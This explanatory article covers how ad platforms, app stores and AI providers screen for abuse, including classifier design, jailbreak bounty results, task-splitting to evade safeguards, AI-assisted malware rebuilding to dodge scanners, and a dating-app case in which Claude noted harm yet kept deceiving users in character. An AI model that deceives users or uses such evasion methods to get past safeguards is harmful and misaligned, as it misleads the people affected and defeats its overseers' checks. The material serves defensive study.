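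Verified advertisers also break the rules. One of Meta's analyses found that advertisers in Taiwan who had submitted their details still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. In late 2024, Chinese agencies that Meta had newly verified were bringing in advertising worth $240 million a year, and half of it violated Meta's rules. Meta learned little about the agencies' clients by checking who the agencies were. Scammers can also buy someone else's account or use AI to forge documents. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.

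Meta has since expanded advertiser verification. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. The share of advertisers who are verified can be much lower than their share of revenue, because a few large companies spend so much. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) quotes Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, who said in November that Meta had verified 50% of "our advertisers", without making clear whether that meant worldwide.

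On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to introduce adequate measures against fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of views in the European Union, and named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in a year.

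### Why removal totals say little about missed scams

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives even larger totals, with 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed and 24.9 million advertiser accounts suspended. About 602 million of the ads and 4 million of the accounts were connected with scams. The other ads broke various rules, including those on trademarks, gambling and adult content.

The report also states that Google blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before anyone saw them, but this percentage excludes the ads Google missed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) have the same limit. They state that Meta took down 92% of the scam ads it removed in 2025 before anyone reported them.

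Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. According to PPC Land, Google suspended 12.7 million accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. Google attributes the fall in 2025 to greater precision, and says it reduced incorrect suspensions by 80%. That may well be right, but suspensions would also fall if there were fewer scammers or if Google missed more of them. The 80% figure is hard to assess without the number of incorrect suspensions in either year.

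Even a rough estimate of what got through, such as Meta's disputed 10%, is more useful than any of these totals. A good estimate would need a random sample of the ads that users saw.

Regulators in Japan tried a simpler test, searching Meta's Ad Library for obvious scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people were using in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Stone told Reuters that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, since Meta removed them from both. That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but the regulators could no longer infer much from clean searches about scams that used other words.

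## Why do malicious apps pass store review and malware scanners?

Developers have to upload an app to a store before anyone can download it there, so the store can examine the app itself, whereas a crawler receives only what a website's owner sends it. Antivirus companies, whose scanners look for malicious software (malware) on phones and computers, can examine the same file. Malicious apps still get through, often because the harmful code is missing from the uploaded file or stays inactive during the test.

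### Reading the code and running it

Static analysis means inspecting a program's code without running it. The simplest kind searches the file for signatures, which are patterns analysts have extracted from known malware. Other static checks look at what the app could do, for instance whether a simple game contains code for sending text messages. Static analysis is fast and can cover parts of a program that rarely run.

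A scan of the submitted app can't find code that the app downloads only after installation, and signatures of known malware don't help against new malware. Obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it works as before but is much harder to read, also makes malicious code harder to detect. Honest developers obfuscate their apps too, to stop competitors from copying their work, so a store can't treat obfuscation as proof that an app is malicious. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (2025) reports that obfuscation in Google's app store increased by nearly 13% between 2016 and 2023.

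Scanners often disagree about the same file. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) used VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, to examine a collection of stalkerware, apps that let someone secretly monitor another person's phone. Almost every app that VirusTotal could analyse was flagged by at least one engine, but the average app was flagged by only 29% of about 61 engines. Some of this disagreement probably arises because antivirus companies draw the line between malware and "potentially unwanted" programs in different places. An app that reports a phone's location, for example, may be used by a stalker or a worried parent.

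Dynamic analysis runs the app in a test environment, often a simulated phone, and records what it does. Obfuscation offers less protection here, because the app has to carry out its harmful actions to achieve anything. But the test covers only what happens during that run, so it misses harmful code that starts a week later or runs only in another country.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly identify every virus. He defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

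The proof starts by supposing that someone has written a perfect detector. It accepts any program, always finishes, and correctly labels the program "virus" or "not a virus". Someone else could then write a program that contains a copy of this detector and first runs it on the program's own code. If the result is "virus", the program does nothing further. If the result is "not a virus", it infects other programs.

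The detector mislabels this new program whichever answer it returns. If it returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If it returns "not a virus", the program infects others, so it is one. The same construction defeats any detector, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this for every case. Suppose someone takes any program, removes its ability to change other files permanently, and attaches a virus that starts only when the program finishes. The combination infects other programs if and only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Similar arguments apply to almost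 any other behaviour that a scanner might look for.

Cohen also considered detecting viruses by their behaviour, but noted that they use the same system services as legitimate programs, so someone first has to define which uses are legitimate. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which may be malware or an ad blocker that the computer's owner wanted. Larkfield's reminders raise the same difficulty, because the same action can be acceptable or wrong depending on the circumstances.

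The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it sets no minimum error rate for the programs people actually write, so a scanner could still be right about nearly all of them. Evans points out that a detector can avoid all false positives by flagging nothing, or catch every virus by flagging everything, and that antivirus companies have to settle somewhere in between. A gatekeeper can also restrict what a program can do without first deciding whether it is malicious.

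Cohen favoured imperfect detection. He suggested watching for events that are rare in normal use and reporting them when they exceed some threshold, even if this meant flagging some harmless programs and missing some viruses. He also recognised that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

### How apps recognised Google's test phones

Bouncer was Google's first well-known gatekeeper for Android apps. *Android and Security* (Lockheimer, 2012) announced it in February 2012, after it had been running for some time. Bouncer checked each new app for known malware, compared it with earlier apps, and ran it on a simulated phone in Google's data centres. It also rescanned apps already in the store and examined new developer accounts, partly to keep repeat offenders out.

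Hiroshi Lockheimer, then Google's vice president of engineering for Android, wrote that the number of potentially malicious downloads fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011. Android was growing very quickly at the time, which makes the fall more impressive. However, Google could count only the downloads it recognised as potentially malicious.

In June 2012, security researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller showed that an app could detect when Bouncer was testing it. They submitted an app that connected back to them, which let them look around the simulated phone during the test. According to Trend Micro's *A look at Google Bouncer*, they found that the simulated phones all used the same account and held almost no contacts or photos, and that Bouncer tested each app for only five minutes. A malicious app could check for these signs and behave normally until it reached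 a real phone. Trend Micro adds that Bouncer used only dynamic analysis, although this doesn't quite fit Google's description of checks for known malware.

Oberheide estimated that the pair had found at least 20 ways past Bouncer, according to Dark Reading's *Google Play exploits bypass malware checks*. Google caught them a couple of times, and Oberheide believed a human reviewer had looked at their app after Bouncer flagged it. He admitted they had been "pretty blatant" about their probing, but they were still able to keep trying until they understood the system.

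Google reportedly changed some of Bouncer's characteristics afterwards. But as Oberheide explained, Google was trying to build a fake phone that an app could not distinguish from a real one. Google has to remove every reliable difference between the two, because a developer needs only one to detect the fake.

Developers could also get past Bouncer by leaving the harmful code out of the first version. Trend Micro describes two fake apps that used this method in 2012. They downloaded the code after installation and stayed in the store for two weeks. Apple's review had a similar weakness. Miller had earlier got a demonstration app of this kind into the App Store, and Apple banned him from its developer programme for a year.

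### SlopAds: fraud for selected users only

Some cloaked websites show different content depending on how a visitor arrived, and a group of Android developers used the same idea in SlopAds, a fraud scheme that the security company HUMAN disclosed in September 2025. Abel, Kaye and colleagues (2025), in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, identified 224 apps with more than 38 million downloads from Google Play. The apps opened web pages in hidden windows and clicked on the ads there, so advertisers paid for views and clicks that no person had made. At its peak, the scheme generated 2.3 billion bid requests a day, each offering advertisers an ad space to buy.

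An app committed fraud only if its user had come to the store through one of the group's own ads. People who found the app in the store themselves got what the description promised, and a reviewer who installed it directly would have seen nothing wrong. Static analysis of the uploaded file would not have found the main fraud code, because the app downloaded it later. The apps also checked for signs that someone was examining them.

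Fewer phones took part in the fraud than the 38 million downloads suggest, since direct installs never triggered it. Owners of the affected phones had little reason to complain, because the advertisers lost the money.

HUMAN found the scheme by following the advertising traffic. The company sells protection against ad fraud, so it sees requests from many apps. Its researchers noticed unusual patterns in these requests, traced the patterns to websites that promoted the apps, and eventually found more than 300 related domains. The group could hide the fraud from a store reviewer, but it had to send requests to advertisers to earn money.

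Google removed all the apps HUMAN identified. Play Protect, the scanner built into most Android phones, began warning users who still had them installed. But the group was still trying to get new apps into the store while the researchers were writing their report.

HUMAN Security's *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme* (2026) describes another set of ad fraud apps, which were downloaded 24 million times. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) reports a single campaign with more than 1,900 adware apps, which make money from intrusive or deceptive advertising.

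### How often unwanted apps reach users

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) measured how common unwanted apps are among everything people install, which counts of known schemes don't show. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* uses records from 12 million Android devices that ran a large security vendor's software between June and September 2019. It counts an app as unwanted if enough of VirusTotal's engines flagged it, so the category includes adware and similar nuisances as well as outright malware.

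Google Play was the source of 87% of all installs and 67% of unwanted ones. Only 0.6% of its installs were unwanted, compared with an average of 3.2% from other app stores and 3.8% from web downloads. Google's review evidently keeps out many unwanted apps, or at least Google Play is a much safer source than most of the alternatives.

Yet between 10% and 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in those four months, depending on how many engines had to agree that an app was unwanted. A small risk per app adds up because people install many apps. If someone installs 30 apps and each has an independent 0.6% chance of being unwanted, the chance of getting at least one unwanted app is about one in six.

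These figures are seven years old, and they come from people who had chosen to install security software, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. They are also conservative, because Kotzias and colleagues treated an app as harmless if VirusTotal had no record of it. A well-disguised app like those in SlopAds could have counted as harmless until someone exposed it.

Google's totals cover the apps it stopped. Google reports the 2025 figures, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives those for 2023 and 2024.

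| Year | Apps blocked from Google Play | Developer accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 |

Google credits its protections with discouraging bad actors from submitting apps. But the decline, like the fall in its ad account suspensions, could also mean that Google missed more bad actors. The totals include every kind of policy violation, not just malware. Google also expanded the checks that help developers fix common mistakes before they submit an app, which would reduce rejections even if just as many criminals applied.

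Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and in 2025 it added its latest generative AI models to help human reviewers find malicious patterns. Some fairly obvious fakes still get through. Gangwar (2026), in *Yikes*, describes a fake version of Google's own Chrome browser that reached over 100,000 downloads on Google Play before Google removed it in October. Its developer had paid for an ad that put it at the top of the store's search results for "Chrome".

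### What developer verification adds

On 30 September 2026, Google extended its proof-of-identity requirement to Android developers who distribute apps outside Google Play, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google's *Android developer verification* lists seven participating stores, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi's GetApps. Users of certified Android devices can no longer install an app from these stores in the normal way unless its developer has verified their identity and registered the app.

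Google will start extending its developer verification requirement to the rest of the world in January 2027, and over several months the requirement will cover every source of apps, including downloads from websites. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs. We can learn little about malware from this figure, because malicious apps also make up a small share of installs and a registered app can still be malicious.

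There are two main exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without showing a government ID, which also limits how many people a dishonest hobbyist could reach. Experienced users can install unregistered apps through a slower procedure, which Google (2026) says includes security checkpoints against scammers who pressure people into installing something.

As with advertisers, verifying developers makes it harder for them to return after a ban, but it doesn't test what their apps do. Google verified developers on Google Play before it extended the rules, and the fake Chrome still appeared there. The wider rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on malware.

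### What happens when malware is cheap to rebuild

Antivirus companies have long relied on making attackers redo their work. Once analysts identify a piece of malware and distribute a signature for it, scanners can block it. The attackers then have to build a new version, which used to take time and skilled people.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group, which it calls GTG-20006, that used AI to reduce the work of evading detection. The group's AI agents checked whether security products flagged its malware and rebuilt flagged malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mainly organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It considers the group's activity consistent with public reporting on the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard.

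The faster attackers can rebuild malware, the more of the time it goes undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders need three days to recognise each new version. If attackers then take 27 days to replace it, the malware goes undetected for three days in every 30. If they take one day, it goes undetected for three days in every four, even though defenders now produce a new signature every four days instead of every 30.

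Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". This warning applies to defences that rely on static detection alone. Rebuilding a program changes how its code looks, but the program still has to steal the files or passwords that its makers want, so defenders can watch for the theft as well. Defenders can also use AI to write signatures faster. In the example, if they took half a day instead of three days, the malware would go undetected for only a third of the time, even with one-day rebuilds.

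### Why checks after release matter more

A store reviews a new app when it has the least evidence about it. The app has no users, no complaints and no traffic, and the developer knows it will be tested. After release, the app runs on real phones and has to do whatever earns its developer money. The developer may also change the app through an update or a later download, so that people are using something different from what the store approved.

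Scanners also improve with time. *Careful About What App Promotion Ads Recommend!* (2024) looked for malware by mapping which apps advertise which others. Its detector identified 28 malicious apps that scanners had first labelled benign and only later recognised as malicious. The study also found 190 apps uploaded to Google Play in February 2023 that had no VirusTotal verdict at first but had one by August. A store that relied on scanners' verdicts at upload would have missed these later verdicts.

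A rule-breaking app can stay in a store long after the first review fails to catch it. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) measured how long rule-breaking extensions remained in Google's store for Chrome browser extensions. Malicious ones lasted a median of 282 days before Google removed them, and those with other policy violations lasted 743 days. Of the rule-breaking extensions that had passed vetting, 59% stayed for more than a year.

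Malicious extensions stay available for so long that even a slow second check is valuable. If Google had caught a typical one after 30 days, it would have been available for almost 90% less time. A phishing page, by contrast, does most of its damage within a day, so a check a month later would be useless. App stores can also act on copies people have already installed. Google could remotely remove malicious apps from phones even in Bouncer's time.

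The first review is still worth doing because it stops crude malware before anyone installs it, and any later check comes too late for some users. But a developer who can pass the first review will probably pass the same test again, so the later check needs new evidence. For example, advertising traffic exposed the SlopAds apps, but running them on a simulated phone every week might never have done so.

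An AI provider that has kept old requests can also recheck them with a better classifier, or in light of what the customer did next. It can then close the account, but it can't take back the answers the customer has already received.

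## Can a filter recognise a harmful purpose in a single request?

Because an AI provider can't take an answer back, it tries to stop harmful answers before they reach the customer. Filters have become good at recognising forbidden content, at least in the few subjects for which Anthropic has published tests. Recognising why someone wants an answer is a different problem, and in some subjects the text of a request doesn't contain that information.

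### How Anthropic trains its filters

Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, using a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model then writes many sample requests and answers for every category on the list. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) translated and reworded these samples, rewrote some in the style of known attacks, and added harmless requests collected from contractors. They trained the classifiers on the result. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers.

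The 2025 system had two classifiers. One classified the request before the model answered, and the other classified the answer as the model produced it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the whole answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Customers can therefore read an answer as it appears, but the system can't withdraw the part it has already shown. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

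### What the 2025 tests measured

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

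A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, was much more selective. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The model refused 14% of them on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a rise too small to rule out chance. Running the model with them took 23.7% more computation. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic, so covering more subjects seems to have caused more mistakes.

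In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the chemical weapons version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did. One of them used a method that Anthropic judged universal. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

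### Cheaper filters in 2026

Testers later got past the 2025 design by exploiting its separate checks on requests and answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This "exchange classifier" was harder to get around but cost about 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they added a cheaper first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

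In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. While a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations, which represent what it is working on. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results to get a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A single odd token can produce a misleadingly high score, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training.

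If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a small Claude model also examines the exchange. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Combining them works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The table compares the final version with the earlier designs. A serious bypass is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

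| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious bypasses. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the paid testing programme also found universal ways to bypass the two-stage version that lacks the probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

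Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% in 2025. The new design explains little of that drop, because their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The average also hides differences between users. At the same overall setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers.

In all these tests, people asked for content that the rules forbid to everyone. They could disguise the wording, but nobody sent a permitted question for a forbidden purpose. We therefore can't infer from the 95% how often a filter would catch Larkfield's payment reminders.

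### Blocking a whole subject

Anthropic's older biology filters were meant mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic was no longer confident that such narrow filters were enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes additional classifiers that respond to whole topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one of them triggers, a less capable model answers instead.

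At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers have a much broader scope.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. This let it release the model for other work without waiting weeks or months for a better filter. In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

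Most people who ask about their lab results or their biology homework should now get an answer from Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, as do some very likely harmless questions that fall within a safety margin around the dual-use subjects. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on the content it is meant to block but doesn't publish a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether reducing false positives also lowered the detection rate.

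The safety margin also depends on the model behind the filter. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, although the company let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. A question can be allowed on one model and blocked on another, even when the same person asks it for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that the stricter filters keep misuse away from the strongest models. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic found only one case involving Fable or its sister model Mythos, an attempt to copy the model's abilities. However, the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that time. Anthropic could also report only the misuse it had detected.

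### Four research projects and what the filter did

The same report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not assert that the working scientists involved intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the problem "an incredibly nuanced situation". In the first case, the filter blocked a grant application. The other four show more clearly the limits of what a filter can determine.

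In the second case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a dangerous virus. The research could help scientists recognise a natural threat early, or help someone create a new threat. Anthropic's filters block this subject on its stronger models, and all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that Claude mainly provided clerical help with planning and data analysis, and that a stronger model could have helped much more.

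Anthropic considers this a success, and it probably was one. The filter blocked the subject for everyone, so limiting the help didn't depend on detecting the researcher's motives. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the researcher tried the stronger models and was refused, so we can only infer that the filter affected which model the researcher chose.

In the third case, a customer of a reseller relay used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on another group of viruses. The filter did not block it, because the work was dual use and its stated aim was benign. Anthropic points out that the findings would be equally useful to someone with the opposite aim. The account had suspicious features, such as a randomly generated email address and logins that Anthropic traced to a network it had already banned, but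 none of these appeared in the application.

The fourth and fifth cases were toxin projects. In one, a researcher built a collection of natural toxins and a system for designing new molecules from them, with the stated goal of developing medicines. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and used Claude to write its quarterly progress reports. The filter interfered little with either project. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filter was meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and this was expert work on new compounds.

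The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the descriptions of some substances vague in the progress reports. A person reading the exchange might notice this clue, but it is a weak one because scientists also keep details vague to protect unpublished results or a future patent.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported countries. The researchers' location was enough for a ban, so Anthropic did not need to establish what they wanted the toxins for.

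### Do these cases show that intent can't be identified?

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent "in highly technical dual-use areas". It adds that "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities.

The conclusion may be right, but the cases don't establish it. The filter let the toxin projects through because Anthropic hadn't built it to stop them, so their passing doesn't show what a filter built for that purpose could do. Anthropic also doesn't know whether any of the researchers meant harm, so nobody can tell whether letting a project through was a mistake.

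A proper test would need a set of research projects whose real purposes were known, some peaceful and some not, with the obvious signs removed. Researchers could then measure how often a classifier, or a panel of biologists, told them apart. Such a set would be difficult to assemble because hostile programmes rarely publish their files. Five cases that Anthropic selected because they were notable are no substitute. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

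A filter may miss a harmful purpose because the person making the request doesn't know about it. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of those who did had asked an AI model for help, even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception, because the harmful purpose belonged to the people who ran the programme.

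This argument shows that some purposes can't be detected from a request, however good the filter is, but it doesn't rule out detecting others. Anthropic says that exchanges that look harmless individually can show clear warning signs when it analyses them in context. Unsophisticated users also sometimes state their plans. A filter can catch them, which is worthwhile even if it misses the professionals.

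### When content alone is enough

A provider can often make a good decision without knowing a customer's purpose. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who send a particular request would use the answer to cause harm *H*, and that each of the others would gain a benefit *B* from it. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

If one sender in 100,000 is malicious, the harm that sender could do has to be about 100,000 times the benefit to each honest sender to justify refusing everyone. Detailed instructions for making mustard gas easily meet this condition, because very few honest people need them and they could cause many deaths. A filter can refuse such requests by recognising the content, without knowing whether the person asking is a terrorist or merely curious. School chemistry, by contrast, helps millions of students and adds little to what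 a poisoner could find in a textbook.

The wording of a request helps the filter if malicious customers phrase their requests differently from honest ones. The filter can then sort requests into groups with different values of *q* and refuse only the worst group. If both kinds of customer send the same words, *q* is the same for every request, and the provider has to answer everyone or refuse everyone.

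Requests about virology and toxicology are hard to filter because both *H* and *B* may be very large and nobody knows *q*. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked all work on venom would have blocked this research too. If the filter instead passes such requests to a weaker model, an honest researcher loses only the difference between the two models' answers, but a malicious one still gets the weaker model's help.

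In cybersecurity, a filter usually can't detect whether the system's owner has given permission. It can still block the most dangerous tasks for everyone, as Anthropic's does, but this also blocks some professional defenders.

A filter that sees only the content of a request is least useful against fraud, because the text a fraudster needs is usually harmless. Anthropic found a real equivalent of Larkfield in a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised human matches but mostly supplied AI personas run by Claude. At least 25,000 people talked to these personas over two weeks in April 2026. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companionship app, and no single exchange showed that the apps' users were paying for people who didn't exist.

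The instructions did tell the personas never to disclose that they were automated. A filter could look for that instruction, but it would also catch apps whose users know they are talking to software. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when someone mentioned a serious illness, but still carried on in character.

### What theory proves about filters

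Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to make a more general argument against filters. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open. In a version from 1996, the solver starts with a number and squares it *t* times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes that multiply to *N* and can use them to skip most of the work. The puzzle is secure if everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, which cryptographers assume but haven't proved.

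Ball and colleagues construct a model that finds such a puzzle in a prompt, solves it, and follows the harmful instruction inside. The prompt reads like any innocent request, but there are a vast number of ways to phrase such a request, and the choice of phrasing encodes the puzzle. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

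The assumption about speed is realistic because providers check every request and so want filters that use much less compute than the model. If a filter were as powerful as the model, providers might as well use it in the model's place, and they would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

Two other theorems rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions and cover filters that can run for much longer. But both assume that the model cooperates with the malicious user, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the user can encrypt messages with. Another theorem extends the main result to filters that can rewrite a prompt as well as reject it.

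For filters that check answers, Ball and colleagues prove that every model has a counterpart, about equally fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But they also choose the definition of harm in their proof, and the filter has no access to it. They agree that a filter is easy to build when anyone can judge the harm from the answer itself, as with a recipe for a poison gas. They have harder cases in mind, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending dropping certain kinds of client.

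Like Cohen's proof about computer viruses, these theorems show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. No one has shown that Claude or any other commercial model behaves like the ones in the proofs. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be "contrived", but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter is unbeatable, but no one can use it to predict a detection rate.

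The theorems also apply only to filters outside the model. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues use reads the model's activations as the model runs, so it might detect signs of a hidden instruction after the model has unlocked it, though nobody has proved that it would. Ball and colleagues conclude that a safeguard needs access to the model's internals, and the probe has that access.

Even a filter with full access would not solve Larkfield's case, because a request for a payment reminder contains no hidden instruction to find.

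## Does monitoring a whole account reveal what single requests hide?

Providers search the histories of accounts like Larkfield's for signs of a purpose that no single request reveals. This works fairly well when a customer has split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, because a monitor can recognise the task by reassembling them. It works less well when every request is ordinary work and only facts outside the account make the project harmful.

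### How ordinary requests add up to a harmful project

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, to earn money for their country's weapons programmes. About 61% of their activity was programming the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26% was general programming. Their employers wanted this work, so the requests looked like any other programmer's. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and information from partners.

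A long history helps a monitor only if violators' requests differ at least slightly from honest ones. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a violator, and that an account keeps sending requests of a kind that violators send twice as often as honest customers. After *n* such requests, the odds that the account belongs to a violator are

(1/999) × 2^*n*.

One request raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, which wouldn't justify even a warning. Ten requests raise it to about 51%, and fifteen to 97%. The calculation assumes that each request is independent evidence, but an honest programmer who asks one question about password security will probably ask several more, so in practice the evidence builds up more slowly.

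If violators and honest customers send the same requests equally often, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1, and the probability stays the same however long the monitoring lasts. This would be true of Larkfield if its disguise were perfect, but it leaves a little evidence because it never sends a receipt.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Some customers deliberately split their tasks across sessions. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes an Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons also divided its work so that no single session revealed the aim. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

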